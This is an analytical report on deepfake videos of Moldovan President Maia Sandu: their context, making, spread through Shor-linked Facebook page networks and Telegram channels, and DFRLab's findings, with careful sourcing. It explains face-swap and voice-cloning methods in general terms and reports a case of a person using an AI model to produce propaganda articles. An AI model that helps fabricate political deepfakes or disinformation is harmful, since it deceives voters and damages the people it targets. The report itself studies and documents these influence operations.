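# Pro-Russian deepfake videos of Moldovan President Maia Sandu

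## Moldova's elections and the people involved

Since 2023, anonymous advertisers and pro-Russian channels have circulated deepfake videos of Maia Sandu, the president of Moldova. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Some of the videos of Sandu ran as Facebook advertisements before the local elections of November 2023. On 29 December 2023, a channel on the messaging app Telegram published a fabricated New Year video of her, and her office denied it the same day. More fakes followed up to the parliamentary election of September 2025. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has investigated the pro-Russian networks active on Moldovan social media during this period.

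### A country between the EU and Russia

Moldova is a former Soviet republic between Romania and Ukraine, with a population of about 2.4 million, excluding the breakaway region of Transnistria. It became a candidate for EU membership in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. EU leaders agreed to open accession talks in mid-December 2023, two weeks before the fake New Year video, and the talks formally began in 2024.

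Russia has several ways to put pressure on Moldova. Moscow has had de facto control of Transnistria since 1992, according to EDMO's *What You Need to Know About the Election in Moldova*, a guide from a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. Gagauzia, in the south, is an autonomous region inside Moldova that is largely Russian-speaking and traditionally pro-Russian. Both leading candidates for governor there in spring 2023 were pro-Kremlin. Russia can also apply pressure through energy. It halved its gas deliveries in 2022, and Moldovans' energy prices rose nearly sixfold while inflation reached about 34 percent, according to DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook campaign promoted pro-Russian Shor Party messaging in Moldova*.

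The share of Moldovan citizens who feared war rose from 3 to 36 percent after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to polls cited by Boțan, Culeac and Panainte in *Mapping of Election-Related FIMI Enablers and Incentives in the Republic of Moldova*. (FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference.) Pro-Russian politicians argue that closeness to the EU and Ukraine breaches Moldova's neutrality and could drag it into the war.

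Moldova's official language is Romanian. Russian-speaking ethnic groups made up roughly 15 percent of the population in the 2024 census, and most of their members do not know Romanian, while the Romanian-speaking majority generally understands Russian. A video in Russian can therefore reach almost everyone, including many people who would not understand a denial in Romanian. The name of the language is also a political issue. In 2023 parliament replaced "Moldovan language" with "Romanian language" in the country's laws, and pro-Russian media presented the change as a step towards losing statehood.

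Sandu won the presidency in 2020, and her Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) has governed since 2021. PAS won power mainly by promising to fight corruption and punish those behind the country's big financial scandals, according to *Moldova* (2023) by the Warsaw research centre OSW. Moldova gained EU candidate status and began accession talks under Sandu and PAS, and both campaign on completing the talks, so an attack on Sandu's honesty or competence is also an attack on the country's European course. She was a target before any deepfake appeared. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Corruption and the Kremlin's Malign Influence Operations in Moldova* (2022) describes detailed plans, drawn up with the Kremlin's press secretary before the 2021 parliamentary election, to undermine her and return the country to Russia's sphere of influence. The announcement names people and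 companies but does not include the evidence for this official claim.

### The election calendar

The videos clustered around these votes:

| Date | Vote | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2023 | Local elections | Mayors and local councillors in most of the country |
| 20 October 2024 | Presidential election, first round | Whether any candidate, Sandu included, could win outright |
| 20 October 2024 | Referendum, on the same day | Whether to write the goal of EU membership into the constitution |
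| 3 November 2024 | Presidential runoff | Which of the two leading candidates became president |
| 28 September 2025 | Parliamentary election | All 101 seats in parliament, and through them the government |

EDMO's guide also mistakenly dates the general local elections to 2024. They were held in November 2023, and the advertisements with fake videos of Sandu ran during that campaign.

The presidential and parliamentary votes were closely linked. In April 2024, Ernst (2024) judged in *Moldova's pro-Russian opposition forms new political bloc at Moscow meeting* that PAS would be more likely to lose its parliamentary majority in 2025 if Sandu failed to win a second term. Parliament is elected by proportional representation from closed party lists in a single nationwide constituency. Moldovan authorities keep this system partly so that citizens abroad and residents of Transnistria can take part.

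### Ilan Shor

Ilan Shor (Șor in Romanian) is a businessman and politician who was born in Tel Aviv in 1987 and lived in Moldova for more than twenty years. He was mayor of the town of Orhei, then a member of parliament and leader of the party named after him. In this report, "the Shor network" means the parties, pages and paid activists that promote him.

Shor's legal troubles go back to what Moldovans call the "theft of the century". Between 2012 and 2014, about 13 billion lei disappeared from three banks. The money was then worth around $1 billion, or 12 percent of the country's annual output. Shor chaired the board of one of the banks, Banca de Economii. Prosecutors accused him of getting it to lend to four companies that existed to hide who received the money, and of moving the proceeds in November 2014 through firms in places such as Panama, Cyprus and Singapore. Most of the loans were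 backed by guarantees from Russian banks, but according to prosecutors, those banks later denied issuing them. Also in November 2014, the loan files burned in a car owned by a company tied to Shor. The company said the car had been stolen before the fire.

Two courts convicted him, six years apart, and many reports confuse the two verdicts. The safest chronology is in Curtea Supremă de Justiție's *Decizie cu privire la recurs* (2024), the Supreme Court's ruling on his final appeal:

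- On 21 June 2017 a Chișinău court sentenced Shor to seven and a half years in prison, for causing large-scale damage by deceit and for money laundering. He was under house arrest and the court tried him in person.
- In June 2019, with the appeal pending, he left Moldova without the court's permission and evaded border control.
- On 13 April 2023 the Chișinău Court of Appeal, ruling in his absence, raised the sentence to 15 years and ordered him to repay about 5.29 billion lei.
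- On 12 December 2024 the Supreme Court rejected his lawyers' appeal, and the 15 years stood.

The judges combined twelve years for fraud and six for money laundering into the second sentence of fifteen years, according to the Procuratura Anticorupție's announcement, *The Chișinău Court of Appeals definitively sentenced Ilan Şor to 15 years* (2023). OSW wrongly dates the first sentence to 2015. *Profiting from Propaganda* (Atanasova and Rusu, 2024), a study of Shor's Facebook advertising, wrongly states that the 2017 court convicted him in absentia. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Fugitive Moldovan Oligarch Gets Russian Citizenship* wrongly places the 15-year sentence in June 2023 and his flight after Sandu's election in 2020. He left more than a year before she won, so the second error makes his departure look like a response to her presidency.

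Shor called the 2023 verdict illegal and said it was the government's revenge for his street protests. The appeal took five years, which OSW blames mainly on corruption in the judiciary. According to the Supreme Court, the appeal judges held more than 100 hearings and postponed over half of them because the defence asked for a delay or failed to appear.

He was already under Western sanctions by the time of that verdict. The United States sanctioned him first, on 26 October 2022. The Treasury accused him of working with Russian individuals before the 2021 election to build an alliance that would control Moldova's parliament, and of working with Moscow-based entities in June 2022 to damage the country's EU bid. Britain sanctioned him in December 2022. The EU followed on 30 May 2023, through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2023/1047* (2023), for illegal party financing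 and for directing violent demonstrations with paid protesters. Canada sanctioned him in June 2023. Some later accounts also get these dates wrong. DFRLab dates the American sanctions to December 2022, and Atanasova and Rusu at one point date the European ones to April 2023, when the EU had created the legal framework but not yet listed anyone. Moldova Live's *The EU is extending sanctions against 23 individuals from Moldova* reports that EU governments have since extended the measures to 29 April 2027.

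The Constitutional Court banned the Shor Party on 19 June 2023, after the government complained that the party violated the rule of law and served Russian interests. Three of the court's five judges backed the ban, according to *Moldova bans pro-Russian opposition Shor Party* (Ernst, 2023). The party's members of parliament kept their seats as independents, though Shor had already lost his in April. The party had held only six seats, but it had organised months of protests against Sandu and had just won the governorship of Gagauzia with its candidate, Evghenia Guțul. In August 2025 a court sentenced Guțul to seven years in prison for using Russian money in political campaigns.

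Shor stayed active in politics after the ban. His supporters turned to another party, Chance, which the authorities barred from the November 2023 local elections. In April 2024 he launched a bloc called Victory at a meeting in Moscow, to oppose both the EU referendum and Sandu's re-election. By then he had moved to Moscow from Israel. IPN's *Ilan Shor is allegedly in Russia* reports that, according to Moldovan police, he last left Israel on 1 February 2024. The police also said Interpol's Moscow office had replied that Shor was not a Russian citizen, but in May the Moldovan authorities confirmed that he had obtained Russian citizenship in January.

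In November 2026 anti-corruption prosecutors sent Ilan Shor to trial again, this time over an alleged $452,700 in illegal funding for the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe. PRO TV Chișinău's *Ilan Șor, trimis din nou în judecată* (2026) reports that, according to the prosecutors, the plan was for a party with a pro-European programme to act in Shor's interest. No court has yet ruled on the charge.

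### How a face swap and a cloned voice work

In a face swap, software replaces a filmed performer's face with that of another person, the target. The classic method trains a neural network on many pictures of both people. One part, the encoder, reduces any face to a compact description of its pose, expression and lighting. Another part, the decoder, learns to draw the target's face from such a description. The software then feeds in each frame of the performance, draws the target's face with the performer's expression, and blends it onto the performer's head. The body, hands, clothes and room stay as filmed. Newer tools need only one or two photographs.

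Voice cloning generates speech that imitates a particular person. A speech model turns recordings of that person into a numerical profile of the voice, then uses it to convert a typed script or an actor's recording into speech in that voice. Presidents' voices are easy to clone because hours of their clear speech are public.

A fully generated video has no performer, because a model produces the whole scene from a written description or a still image. Real footage with false subtitles involves no AI, so it is not a deepfake by the definition used here. The invented translation deceives viewers who do not understand the spoken language. Anyone checking a clip may be able to identify a face swap by flaws around the jaw and mouth or by tracing the original video, whereas a Romanian speaker can identify false subtitles by listening.

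### What DFRLab works from

DFRLab works from publicly available material. A typical example is Victoria Olari and Iain Robertson's July 2023 study of advertising for the Shor Party. They took the advertisements and the sums spent from the Meta Ad Library, a public archive run by Facebook's owner. They checked Facebook's record of each page's history and found that some of the advertisers had changed their names within the same few days in March 2023. They also compared the profiles of a set of suspicious commenters and found identical comments, empty friends lists and profile pictures changed on the same day. A reverse image search traced one "angry Moldovan citizen" to photographs of a fashion influencer in London.

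Findings like these are good evidence that accounts are fake and coordinated, but much weaker evidence of who made or paid for the content. Olari and Robertson could not determine whether the fake commenters had any part in the advertising campaign, although both promoted the same party. The archive gives spending and impressions (the number of times an advertisement appeared on a screen) only as ranges, and Atanasova and Rusu found that Meta had removed some pages and advertisements without leaving any record of their budgets.

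### Why Facebook and Telegram matter

Facebook had about 1.3 million users in Moldova in 2024, more than half the population. It sells political advertising, so an unknown page can pay to show a video to people who don't follow it. Moldovan law does little to restrain this. Boțan and colleagues note that the Electoral Code has no specific rules for digital campaigning, and they cite a Central Electoral Commission estimate that real spending on online promotion through third parties was roughly three times the reported amount.

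Telegram became more popular partly because of the state's measures against Russian propaganda. Shortly before the 2023 local elections, the authorities suspended the licences of six television stations, and outlets under such bans quickly moved to Telegram, YouTube and TikTok or to foreign web addresses. Shor's organisers also ran their vote-buying scheme through Telegram groups and chatbots. Fact-checkers find Telegram particularly difficult because harmful content spreads through closed groups that outsiders can barely see into, and corrections often fail to reach the people who saw the original.

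## What the videos showed and how they were made

Journalists and fact-checkers have described four deepfakes of Sandu in enough detail to compare them. In 2023, the makers put her face on footage of performers. One fake from 2025 was a computer-generated music video, and another altered a real speech.

| Date | What the fake Sandu does | Technique | Language | First known place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
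| 3 November 2023 | Resigns and backs a candidate linked to Shor | Face swap and false voice, after real news footage | Unknown | Facebook pages |
| 29 December 2023 | Gives a comic New Year greeting | Probably a face swap on an actress | Unknown, possibly Russian | Telegram channel "Sandu Oficial" |
| By early September 2025 | Performs a rap song about her own failures | Generated video with a human voice | Russian | X |
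| 28–29 September 2025 | Calls Georgia a Russian colony | Real speech with altered face and voice | Romanian, with Russian subtitles | Facebook accounts |

The table leaves out videos that attack Sandu without imitating her. In September 2023, for example, a TikTok account posted a compilation in which American actors greeted Sandu and repeated a Russian phrase meaning "let's bring down Sandu". The actors actually said those words, so the compilation was misleading but not a deepfake.

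### The false resignation of November 2023

The clip from the local election campaign opened with Elena Băncilă, who presents the news programme *Mesager* on the public channel Moldova 1, introducing a message from the president, according to Radio Moldova's *A new deepfake with Maia Sandu on social networks*. It then showed a woman dressed in black with her head covered. She was a real person whose face and voice the makers had replaced with Sandu's. How they produced the voice is unclear. Voice cloning is the most likely method, although a human impressionist could have done it.

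The footage of the presenter was genuine and came from the station's archive, according to #ShePersisted's *Big Tech and the Weaponization of Misogyny in Moldova’s Online Ecosystem* (2024), a study of online attacks on women in politics. That opening probably added more to the clip's credibility than the face swap did, because viewers who recognised the presenter had a reason to trust what came next.

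In the script, Sandu announces that she is leaving office and asks people to vote for the mayoral candidate in Chișinău from Renaissance, a party affiliated with Shor. On 3 November, the day the fakes appeared, Prime Minister Dorin Recean announced that Shor's other party, Chance, had been banned from the race. Shor's supporters then needed another party to vote for. But the makers may have picked Renaissance before they knew about the ban, so the timing is weak evidence that they meant to redirect those votes.

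The number of clips is also unclear. Balkan Insight's *Moldova Dismisses Deepfake Video Targeting President Sandu* (2023) reports two deepfakes, which several Facebook pages published on 3 November. #ShePersisted describes one clip containing both the resignation and the appeal for votes, but lists two entries for it in the Meta Ad Library. The counts may differ because one clip ran as two advertisements.

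### What the hijab was meant to suggest

#ShePersisted identifies the performer's clothes as an abaya and hijab, of the kind that conservative Muslim women wear. The study does not interpret the costume, but its wider findings point to a likely purpose. Networks that attack women leaders often use religion and tradition to cast doubt on their character, and posts about Sandu try to portray her as dangerous, corrupt, foreign or immoral. Disinformation in Moldova has also contrasted a morally collapsing West with Russia as the protector of traditional Christian values.

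Most Moldovans are Orthodox Christians, and a president resigning in a hijab would look to some of them like an outsider who had never shared their faith. The makers were probably relying on prejudice against Muslims as well as hostility to a woman in power. A man could be the target of a similar smear about his religion, but here the makers could use a woman's clothing to imply it without stating it in the script.

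The headscarf may also have had a practical use, because a scarf covers the performer's hair, ears and neck. A face swap leaves these unchanged, so they can reveal the fake when they do not match the target's.

#ShePersisted also offers a measure of how much gendered abuse Sandu attracts. Of 6,264 Facebook posts with gendered attacks between January 2020 and December 2023, 5,650 were about her, or 90 percent. Part of that share simply reflects her prominence, since a president gets more attention than any other woman in Moldovan politics. The count covers posts of every kind and gives no figure for deepfakes.

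### Four accounts of the New Year video

Someone set up the Telegram channel "Sandu Oficial" on 28 December 2023, and the New Year video appeared there the next day. The channel had no connection with Sandu or her office. Published descriptions of the video differ widely.

Balkan Insight reported that day that Sandu appears in the video to speak ironically about Moldovans' standard of living, and that the video's makers call George Soros and the United States the "sponsors" of the country's leadership. (Soros is an American philanthropist whom Russian propaganda often portrays as secretly controlling pro-European governments.) In Radio Moldova's account, an actress plays the false president with comic touches, wishing Moldovans a happy New Year and asking them to vote for her in the next presidential election.

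#ShePersisted also mentions living standards, Soros and the United States, but in nearly the same words as Balkan Insight, so this is not independent confirmation. The study changes one detail. Where Balkan Insight calls the "sponsors" claim a central thesis of Russian disinformation, #ShePersisted calls it a central *gendered* theme. That is a stretch, because propagandists accuse male politicians of being Western puppets as well. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Presidency of Moldova Reportedly Refutes Purported Deepfake Video Slandering President Maia Sandu* relies on Balkan Insight's article alone, so it adds no new evidence either.

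POLITICO's account differs from the others. In the version retold in Moldova Live's *Moldova struggles to break free from the grip of Russia’s AI-fueled disinformation*, grainy footage appeared on Telegram just before New Year and quickly spread to Facebook. It seemed to show Sandu banning people from picking rose hips, supposedly to protect the environment. Moldovans make a traditional winter drink from the fruit, and many remember relatives who foraged for food in Soviet times, so a ban would have looked like contempt for the poor.

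Most of these details could belong to a single clip, a mock New Year greeting with sarcasm about how people live, a joke about foreign sponsors and a request for votes in an election ten months away. It is less clear whether the rose hips appeared in the clip, because neither of the two reports from the time mentions them as part of the video. Sandu did mention them in a social media post, which Rusica quotes in *Maia Sandu*, but as something she had heard from people in villages. In the same post she complained separately of "tricked video images".

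POLITICO's reporters were in Moldova around April 2024, about four months after the events, and interviewed Sandu's national security adviser. By then the rumour and the video could easily have merged into one story, since Sandu had addressed both in one message. The makers may also have worked an existing rumour into their script, or POLITICO may have seen another clip. The earlier reports deserve more weight on the video's contents, and until a copy of the original turns up, it is safer to treat the ban as a separate rumour from the same weeks.

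Sandu's office said that the makers had falsified both image and sound, and Radio Moldova refers to an actress. Together, these details suggest a face swap on a filmed performer, as in November. None of the accounts identifies the video's language. Balkan Insight notes that the channels that shared the video usually spread fakes to Russian speakers, so Russian is plausible but unconfirmed.

The video's makers probably aimed mainly to ridicule Sandu. The script reads more like satire than an attempt to fool people, since a politician who wanted votes would not sneer at her citizens' living standards, and the actress plays the role for laughs. But the channel's name means "Official Sandu", and the clip came out two days before the president's real New Year address, when people expected to see her on screen. A viewer who received it from a friend, without the channel's other posts around it,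 could have taken it seriously, and the makers did nothing to warn such viewers that it was a joke.

### Few documented fakes from the 2024 campaign

"Sandu Oficial" kept posting after New Year. At first the channel published about one post a week, often a deepfake that mocked or belittled Sandu, and by May 2024 it published several a week, according to #ShePersisted. Some of the videos later ran as Facebook advertisements. The study describes the script of only the New Year video.

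It is hard to find a deepfake of Sandu from the months before the vote of 20 October 2024 for which anyone has recorded the script, date and technique. Some may still have been made, since a channel that had been producing them regularly in spring had good reason to continue as the election approached. But the documented cases do not support claims that deepfakes of Sandu flooded the 2024 campaign.

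Some of these claims may be based on material other than the Sandu videos. The AI Incident Database lists a manipulated video from October 2024, related to the same election, that targeted Dumitru Alaiba, the minister of economic development. It has a separate entry, from September, on AI-generated media in a Russian campaign in Moldova.

In November 2023 Moldovan police warned of doctored videos in which government officials and bank representatives appeared to recommend an investment platform. The fraudsters used familiar officials because the public trusted them, but their aim was to get people's money, so a tally that includes such videos is a poor measure of political interference.

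### Fakes about Sandu that do not show her

Much of the video material about Sandu in 2025 did not imitate her. In April, the Russian operation Matryoshka, which spreads fake videos through bot accounts, began a large campaign against Moldova on X and Bluesky. Its videos were made to look like the work of international media and academic institutions, and they accused Sandu of winning her election through propaganda and persecuting opponents, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. In *Russia’s Latest Target*, Maitland, Roache and Lee (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, counted 39 false claims from one Russian campaign in three months. Their total counts stories, not deepfakes. The claims in circulation included allegations that Sandu had embezzled $24 million and was addicted to psychotropic drugs.

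A hoax in late July and early August again focused on Sandu's sex. A cloned version of an American celebrity magazine's website carried a false story that she had bought sperm from gay celebrities to have a child. Jones explains in *Online disinformation intensifies ahead of Moldovan parliamentary elections* that the story appealed to prejudices about gender and sexuality. One post spreading the story included an AI-generated clip of an old woman astonished that the president would do such a thing, according to WatchDog.MD (2025), a Moldovan research group. The clip gave viewers an apparently ordinary Moldovan whose disapproval they could share, and it didn't need a likeness of Sandu to do so.

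Two more fakes from the same campaign are easy to confuse with deepfakes of the president. In an AI-generated video on X, a supposed election worker says the government and Sandu have ordered her to interfere in the vote, and shows ballots already marked for PAS. In early September, a deepfake of Prime Minister Recean circulated on Facebook and YouTube with false information about gas prices, according to Moldovan news reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Moldovan Prime Minister with Misinformation* (2025).

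Jones reports that Euronews found deepfakes of Sandu herself on TikTok, alongside fabricated pictures of protesters with anti-EU signs. The message was that NATO and the EU controlled Moldova and that only a defeat for PAS could free it. The article does not give the words the makers had Sandu say.

### The music video of 2025

The best-described fake of that summer is a Russian-language music video that Matryoshka's bots published on X. AFP's *Russia-linked disinfo campaign targets Moldovan election* (2025) calls the song a rap. The lyrics portray Sandu as inconsistent and ineffective, mock Moldova's slow progress towards the EU, and allude to a dispute with the Russian company Gazprom over gas for Transnistria. They also mention Shor, whose Victory bloc the authorities had kept out of the election.

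The Insider's *Kremlin bot network Matryoshka spreads first fake video made with Luma AI* describes a test of the clip with Hive Moderation, a tool that looks for traces of AI generation in pictures and sound. The results indicated that the images came from the video generator of Luma, an American company, and that the sound was most likely a recording of a human voice. If both results are right, the makers had moved from swapping a face on a filmed performer to generating the images, but still found it easier or better to use a real voice.

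This identification depends on one automated detection tool, which could be wrong, so "probably made with Luma" is the safer wording. AFP also names Luma but does not describe a test of its own. Both reports take the link to Matryoshka from the same collective, Antibot4Navalny, which tracks Russian bot accounts and which The Insider also calls Bot Blocker, so they are not independent sources for that link.

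Like the New Year video, the video of Sandu rapping in Russian about her own failures was meant more to make her look ridiculous than to deceive viewers, who would not expect a president to do this. Poor lip movements or an unfamiliar voice would not have spoiled the effect.

### How the music video became confused with the New Year video

The French broadcaster RFI wrongly reported that Matryoshka made the New Year video of December 2023 with Luma AI. Luma released its video generator, Dream Machine, to the public on 12 June 2024, more than five months after the video appeared. The Insider's finding concerns the 2025 music video, which its headline describes as the network's first fake made with Luma. RFI appears to have applied that finding to the wrong video.

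The part about Matryoshka is also doubtful. The Insider reported the operation's first major campaign against Moldova in April 2025, and Maitland and colleagues found no false claims against the country in 2024 from the campaign they tracked. But a Moldovan state body, the Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation, says in *Manipulation tactics, techniques and procedures used by Russia to influence democratic processes* (2025) that Matryoshka had been constantly active in Moldova since September 2023. The report covers May to September 2025 and mentions the earlier activity only in passing. Both dates could be right if the operation began on a small scale in 2023 and expanded in 2025. Even if the centre's date is right, nothing connects Matryoshka with the "Sandu Oficial" video in particular.

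RFI cites VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, but no known VIGINUM report covers a deepfake of Sandu. In February 2024, about six weeks after the New Year video, VIGINUM (2024) published a report on "Portal Kombat", a network of websites with addresses such as pravda-fr and pravda-en. RFI may have had that report in mind. The confusion may also have come from one of Matryoshka's fake videos of April 2025, which was presented as VIGINUM's own work.

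### Checking the "Russian colony" speech

On 28 and 29 September 2025, as Moldovans voted and counted the ballots, Georgian- and Russian-language Facebook accounts and Russian propaganda outlets claimed that Sandu had called Georgia a Russian colony. Some posts included a video in which she appears to say in Romanian, with Russian subtitles, that Georgia has turned its back on European values and that its government has robbed the people of a future in the EU. Georgian fact-checkers from MythDetector examined the clip, and *Deepfake*, by the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media, sets out the evidence.

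The strongest evidence that the video is fake is the original speech of 29 August 2025, which is still on Sandu's official Facebook page. Her clothes and the background match in both videos. In the real speech, which lasts 2 minutes and 28 seconds, she urges Moldovans to choose well in the coming election and does not mention Georgia. Anyone who knows Romanian can play the two recordings and hear where they differ, without special software.

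Sandu's mouth, head and eyes also move unnaturally in the clip, her expressions do not fit together, and her teeth disappear at some moments. Software that puts new words into an existing recording has to redraw the mouth to match the new sound. Teeth are small and appear only briefly between the lips, so a program that draws them well in one frame can leave them out of the next. The faults around the eyes and head suggest that the software changed more than the mouth. The pauses and tone of the voice are unlike Sandu's usual speech.

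MythDetector also used two detection tools, Hive Moderation and InVID, which gave scores of 91 to 99 percent for the sound and 91.5 to 98 percent for the picture. These scores measure the tools' confidence that AI was involved, not the share of the clip that was altered. They are useful support here because they agree with a comparison that anyone can repeat. The music video had no original to compare it with, so the argument depended mostly on the tool.

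The makers forged the spoken Romanian as well as the subtitles, so even a Romanian speaker would have heard no mismatch. Most Georgian and Russian viewers know no Romanian, so they could not judge whether the voice sounded natural. Detector Media suggests that the clip may have been part of an effort to divide Moldovans or mobilise pro-Russian voters. But a Georgian audience is at least as likely a target, because the invented words attack Georgia's government and Georgian- and Russian-language accounts spread the claim on election day and the day after.

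### False claims in 2026

The best-documented cases to emerge in 2026 involve written claims rather than videos. In September the AI company Anthropic reported that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used its Claude model to turn Romanian-language news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. The work also helped spread fabricated claims about Sandu before the 2025 election, according to Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* (2026).

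In October, Nicolau (2026), in *Operațiuni de influență*, traced false claims about Sandu and the Romanian president, Nicușor Dan, to a channel that posed as "Euronews România". The website Pravda Moldova repeated the story and credited it to the Romanian press without naming a publication. The deception lay in using a news organisation's name, and neither case is evidence of a new deepfake video of Sandu.

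## How the videos spread and what DFRLab found about the networks

The deepfakes of Sandu spread through paid Facebook advertisements, posts shared among Telegram channels, and bot accounts on X. The advertisements offer the best evidence about who was responsible, because the Meta Ad Library shows which page ran each one.

### The "Friendly Moldova" page

On 2 May 2023 someone registered a Facebook page under the name "Innovative IdeasExpress YourselfScience Fiction & Fantasy". On 24 September, six weeks before the local elections, its operators renamed it "Friendly Moldova". Facebook listed it as a news website. In November the operators paid to advertise a video in which a deepfake of Sandu resigns. According to Radio Moldova, which traced the page's history, the advertisement cost 2,000 to 2,500 euros and more than a million Facebook and Instagram users saw it.

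The figure of a million probably overstates how many people watched the videos. The Meta Ad Library gives impressions and an estimated audience, which is the number of accounts that fit the advertiser's targeting. Neither measures how many people watched. A million people would have been about three-quarters of Moldova's Facebook users.

The operators also spent about 1,000 euros promoting a clip of Ilan Shor. This is the strongest published evidence about who was behind any deepfake of Sandu, because whoever controlled Friendly Moldova paid to promote both Shor and a fake in which Sandu endorsed a candidate linked to him. That places the advertisement within the Shor network, but it does not show that Shor ordered the video or that the page's operators made it. Sandu's communications adviser, Irina Gotișan-Sotnic, blamed "a criminal group in the interest of a foreign state", but Radio Moldova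 quotes no evidence from her for the foreign link.

### How small a share the deepfakes were

Friendly Moldova was one of many pages promoting Shor. Atanasova and Rusu's study was a joint project of the non-profit Reset.Tech and WatchDog.MD. They began with Shor's own Facebook page, which stopped advertising in late 2022 after the American sanctions. Similar ads then appeared on anonymous pages. The researchers searched the Meta Ad Library for phrases from ads they already knew, and used Shor's name in Russian and Romanian as the main sign that a new ad belonged to the campaign.

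Researchers found more than 800 advertisements on over 150 pages between October 2022 and March 2024. The advertisements cost between 190,000 and 300,000 euros in total and appeared on screens 175 million times, or roughly 135 times for every Facebook user in Moldova.

Deepfakes of Sandu made up just over 3,000 euros of this spending, or 1 percent of the higher estimate and 1.6 percent of the lower one. The Friendly Moldova advertisement alone could account for most of that amount. Shor's own message took up far more of the campaign. About 40 percent of the advertisements showed him speaking, and many promised cheap gas or praised the roads and schools he had paid for.

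Even so, at the campaign's average price, 3,000 euros would have bought between 1.8 and 2.8 million impressions, which is a lot in a small country. The study may also have missed some deepfakes, because Atanasova and Rusu searched for advertisements whose text named Shor, and only in periods when their Moldovan partners noticed activity.

### Pages made in bulk

More than 60 percent of the advertisers in the study came from a large stock of automatically created pages, all with names made of three phrases run together. Atanasova and Rusu identified 88 such phrases and found 346 combinations in use, typically with 21 pages each. They multiplied 21 by the 16,200 possible combinations to estimate that there were about 340,000 pages. This estimate is speculative because it assumes that every combination is used about as often as the 346 they found. They had details for 21,700 pages, most of which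 dated from March and April 2023.

Friendly Moldova fits the pattern closely. It was created just after the peak, and other pages in the study also had names beginning with "Innovative Ideas" or ending with "Science Fiction & Fantasy". Before running advertisements, the operators of such pages added a Moldovan flag or coat of arms, a photograph of a local landmark, a news category and an uplifting proverb in Romanian. A few of the campaign's other pages were older ones that the operators had bought or hijacked. One had belonged to a pastry shop in Barcelona and still showed photographs of cakes when it began running Russian-language advertisements about Shor.

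In July 2024, DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook ad campaign spreads anti-EU messages*, by Victoria Olari, described 36 pages from a later group with much the same history. Their operators had created most of them in April 2023 under names that mixed entertainment and lifestyle themes, then renamed them at around the same times with titles such as "Modern Moldova" and "Shining Moldova". Many gave contact addresses from ProtonMail, an encrypted email service that does not ask for personal details. The pages posted mostly neutral local news, but their advertisements carried Shor's attacks on the EU and the government. The network spent over 33,000 euros from late February to late May 2024.

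The similar names and dates suggest that Friendly Moldova and these 36 pages had a common operator, or at least a common supplier. Other pages from the same stock advertised dubious medical supplements, online games and investment schemes. Some also ran advertisements for Doppelganger, a pro-Kremlin propaganda campaign aimed at France and Germany. If someone was selling or renting ready-made pages to several customers, their shared origin would identify the seller but not the person who paid for the Sandu video.

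Atanasova and Rusu could not establish who funded the campaign or where its operators were. Few of the pages showed a location, and those that did mostly listed the United States or Ukraine. The sponsors' names are no more helpful. In its 2023 investigation, DFRLab found that two accounts sponsoring pro-Shor advertisements, "Glada Bakesu" and "Samira Birca", had changed their profile pictures on the same day, and both claimed to work for a Turkish television series.

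In June 2025, Rusu, Muravschi and Curararu (2025) of WatchDog.MD counted 146 anonymous pages running political advertisements for Shor and 315 more that were ready to. From keywords in the pages' names, they concluded that the pages belonged to a network of at least 2,167 created by the Kremlin. Matching names are good evidence that the pages came from the same source, but they cannot show that the source was the Russian state.

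### How a video travels on Telegram

The New Year video of December 2023 spread differently. It went from the Telegram channel "Sandu Oficial" to other channels for Russian speakers, and perhaps to Facebook. Neither Balkan Insight nor Moldova Live names the other channels or gives view counts.

A better-documented case from three months earlier, the compilation of American actors calling for Sandu's downfall, shows how such a chain works. Someone had probably ordered the clips through Cameo, a website where customers pay celebrities to record personal messages, and given the performers Russian words spelled out in Latin letters. The editor then added misleading subtitles and the logo of TV8, an independent Moldovan channel that had never broadcast the video. DFRLab's *US celebrities unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova’s president* follows the compilation from TikTok to some of Russia's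 pro-war channels:

| Who posted the video | Reported audience |
|---|---|
| TikTok account @oleg_spb2, on 26 September 2023 | No figure |
| Telegram channel "Revival of Moldova" | 490 subscribers |
| Telegram channels Gagauznews and Salut Moldova | 9,703 and 5,654 subscribers |
| Five other pro-Russian Moldovan channels | Over 85,000 views combined |
| Russian pro-war channels Pul N3 and ZERGULIO | 192,000 and 90,000 views |

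The order is certain only for the first three rows. Facebook pages with the same names as the three Telegram channels in those rows also posted the video with an identical caption, which suggests coordination. The channels with the biggest audiences were aimed at supporters of Russia's war, so many of the views probably came from outside Moldova.

Some of these channels appear again in DFRLab's *Moldova in the digital crosshairs of anonymous, pro-Russian Telegram channels* (2024), in which Givi Gigitashvili and Olari examined 41 channels and more than 800,000 posts. The channels constantly promoted one another. One of them, "Moldavian Piston", forwarded over 3,300 posts from the other 40, which forwarded more than 4,200 of its posts. The group was busiest in October 2023, just before the local elections. But the researchers could not confirm that the same people ran the channels, and because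 Telegram protects administrators' identities, it was nearly impossible to tell whether anyone controlled them from abroad.

DFRLab's 2024 reports on the celebrity videos, the anonymous channels, Shor's advertisements and the October vote do not analyse the New Year video, and no DFRLab study of it is known, so it would be wrong to cite DFRLab as having traced the video to Russia or to Shor. Its research shows what kind of channels could have spread such a clip, but a channel can forward a video without having helped make it.

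Sandu's office described the video as part of a "hybrid war" against Moldova but did not say who made it. The creator of "Sandu Oficial" remains unidentified. Some of its later videos ran as Facebook advertisements, which might suggest a connection with the Shor network, but anyone could have downloaded them from a public channel and paid to promote them.

### Paid recruits and forged letters in 2024

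DFRLab's *Malign interference in Moldova ahead of presidential election and European referendum* (2024) describes operations that relied on cash and forged documents before the October 2024 votes. None of the operations it describes used a deepfake of Sandu.

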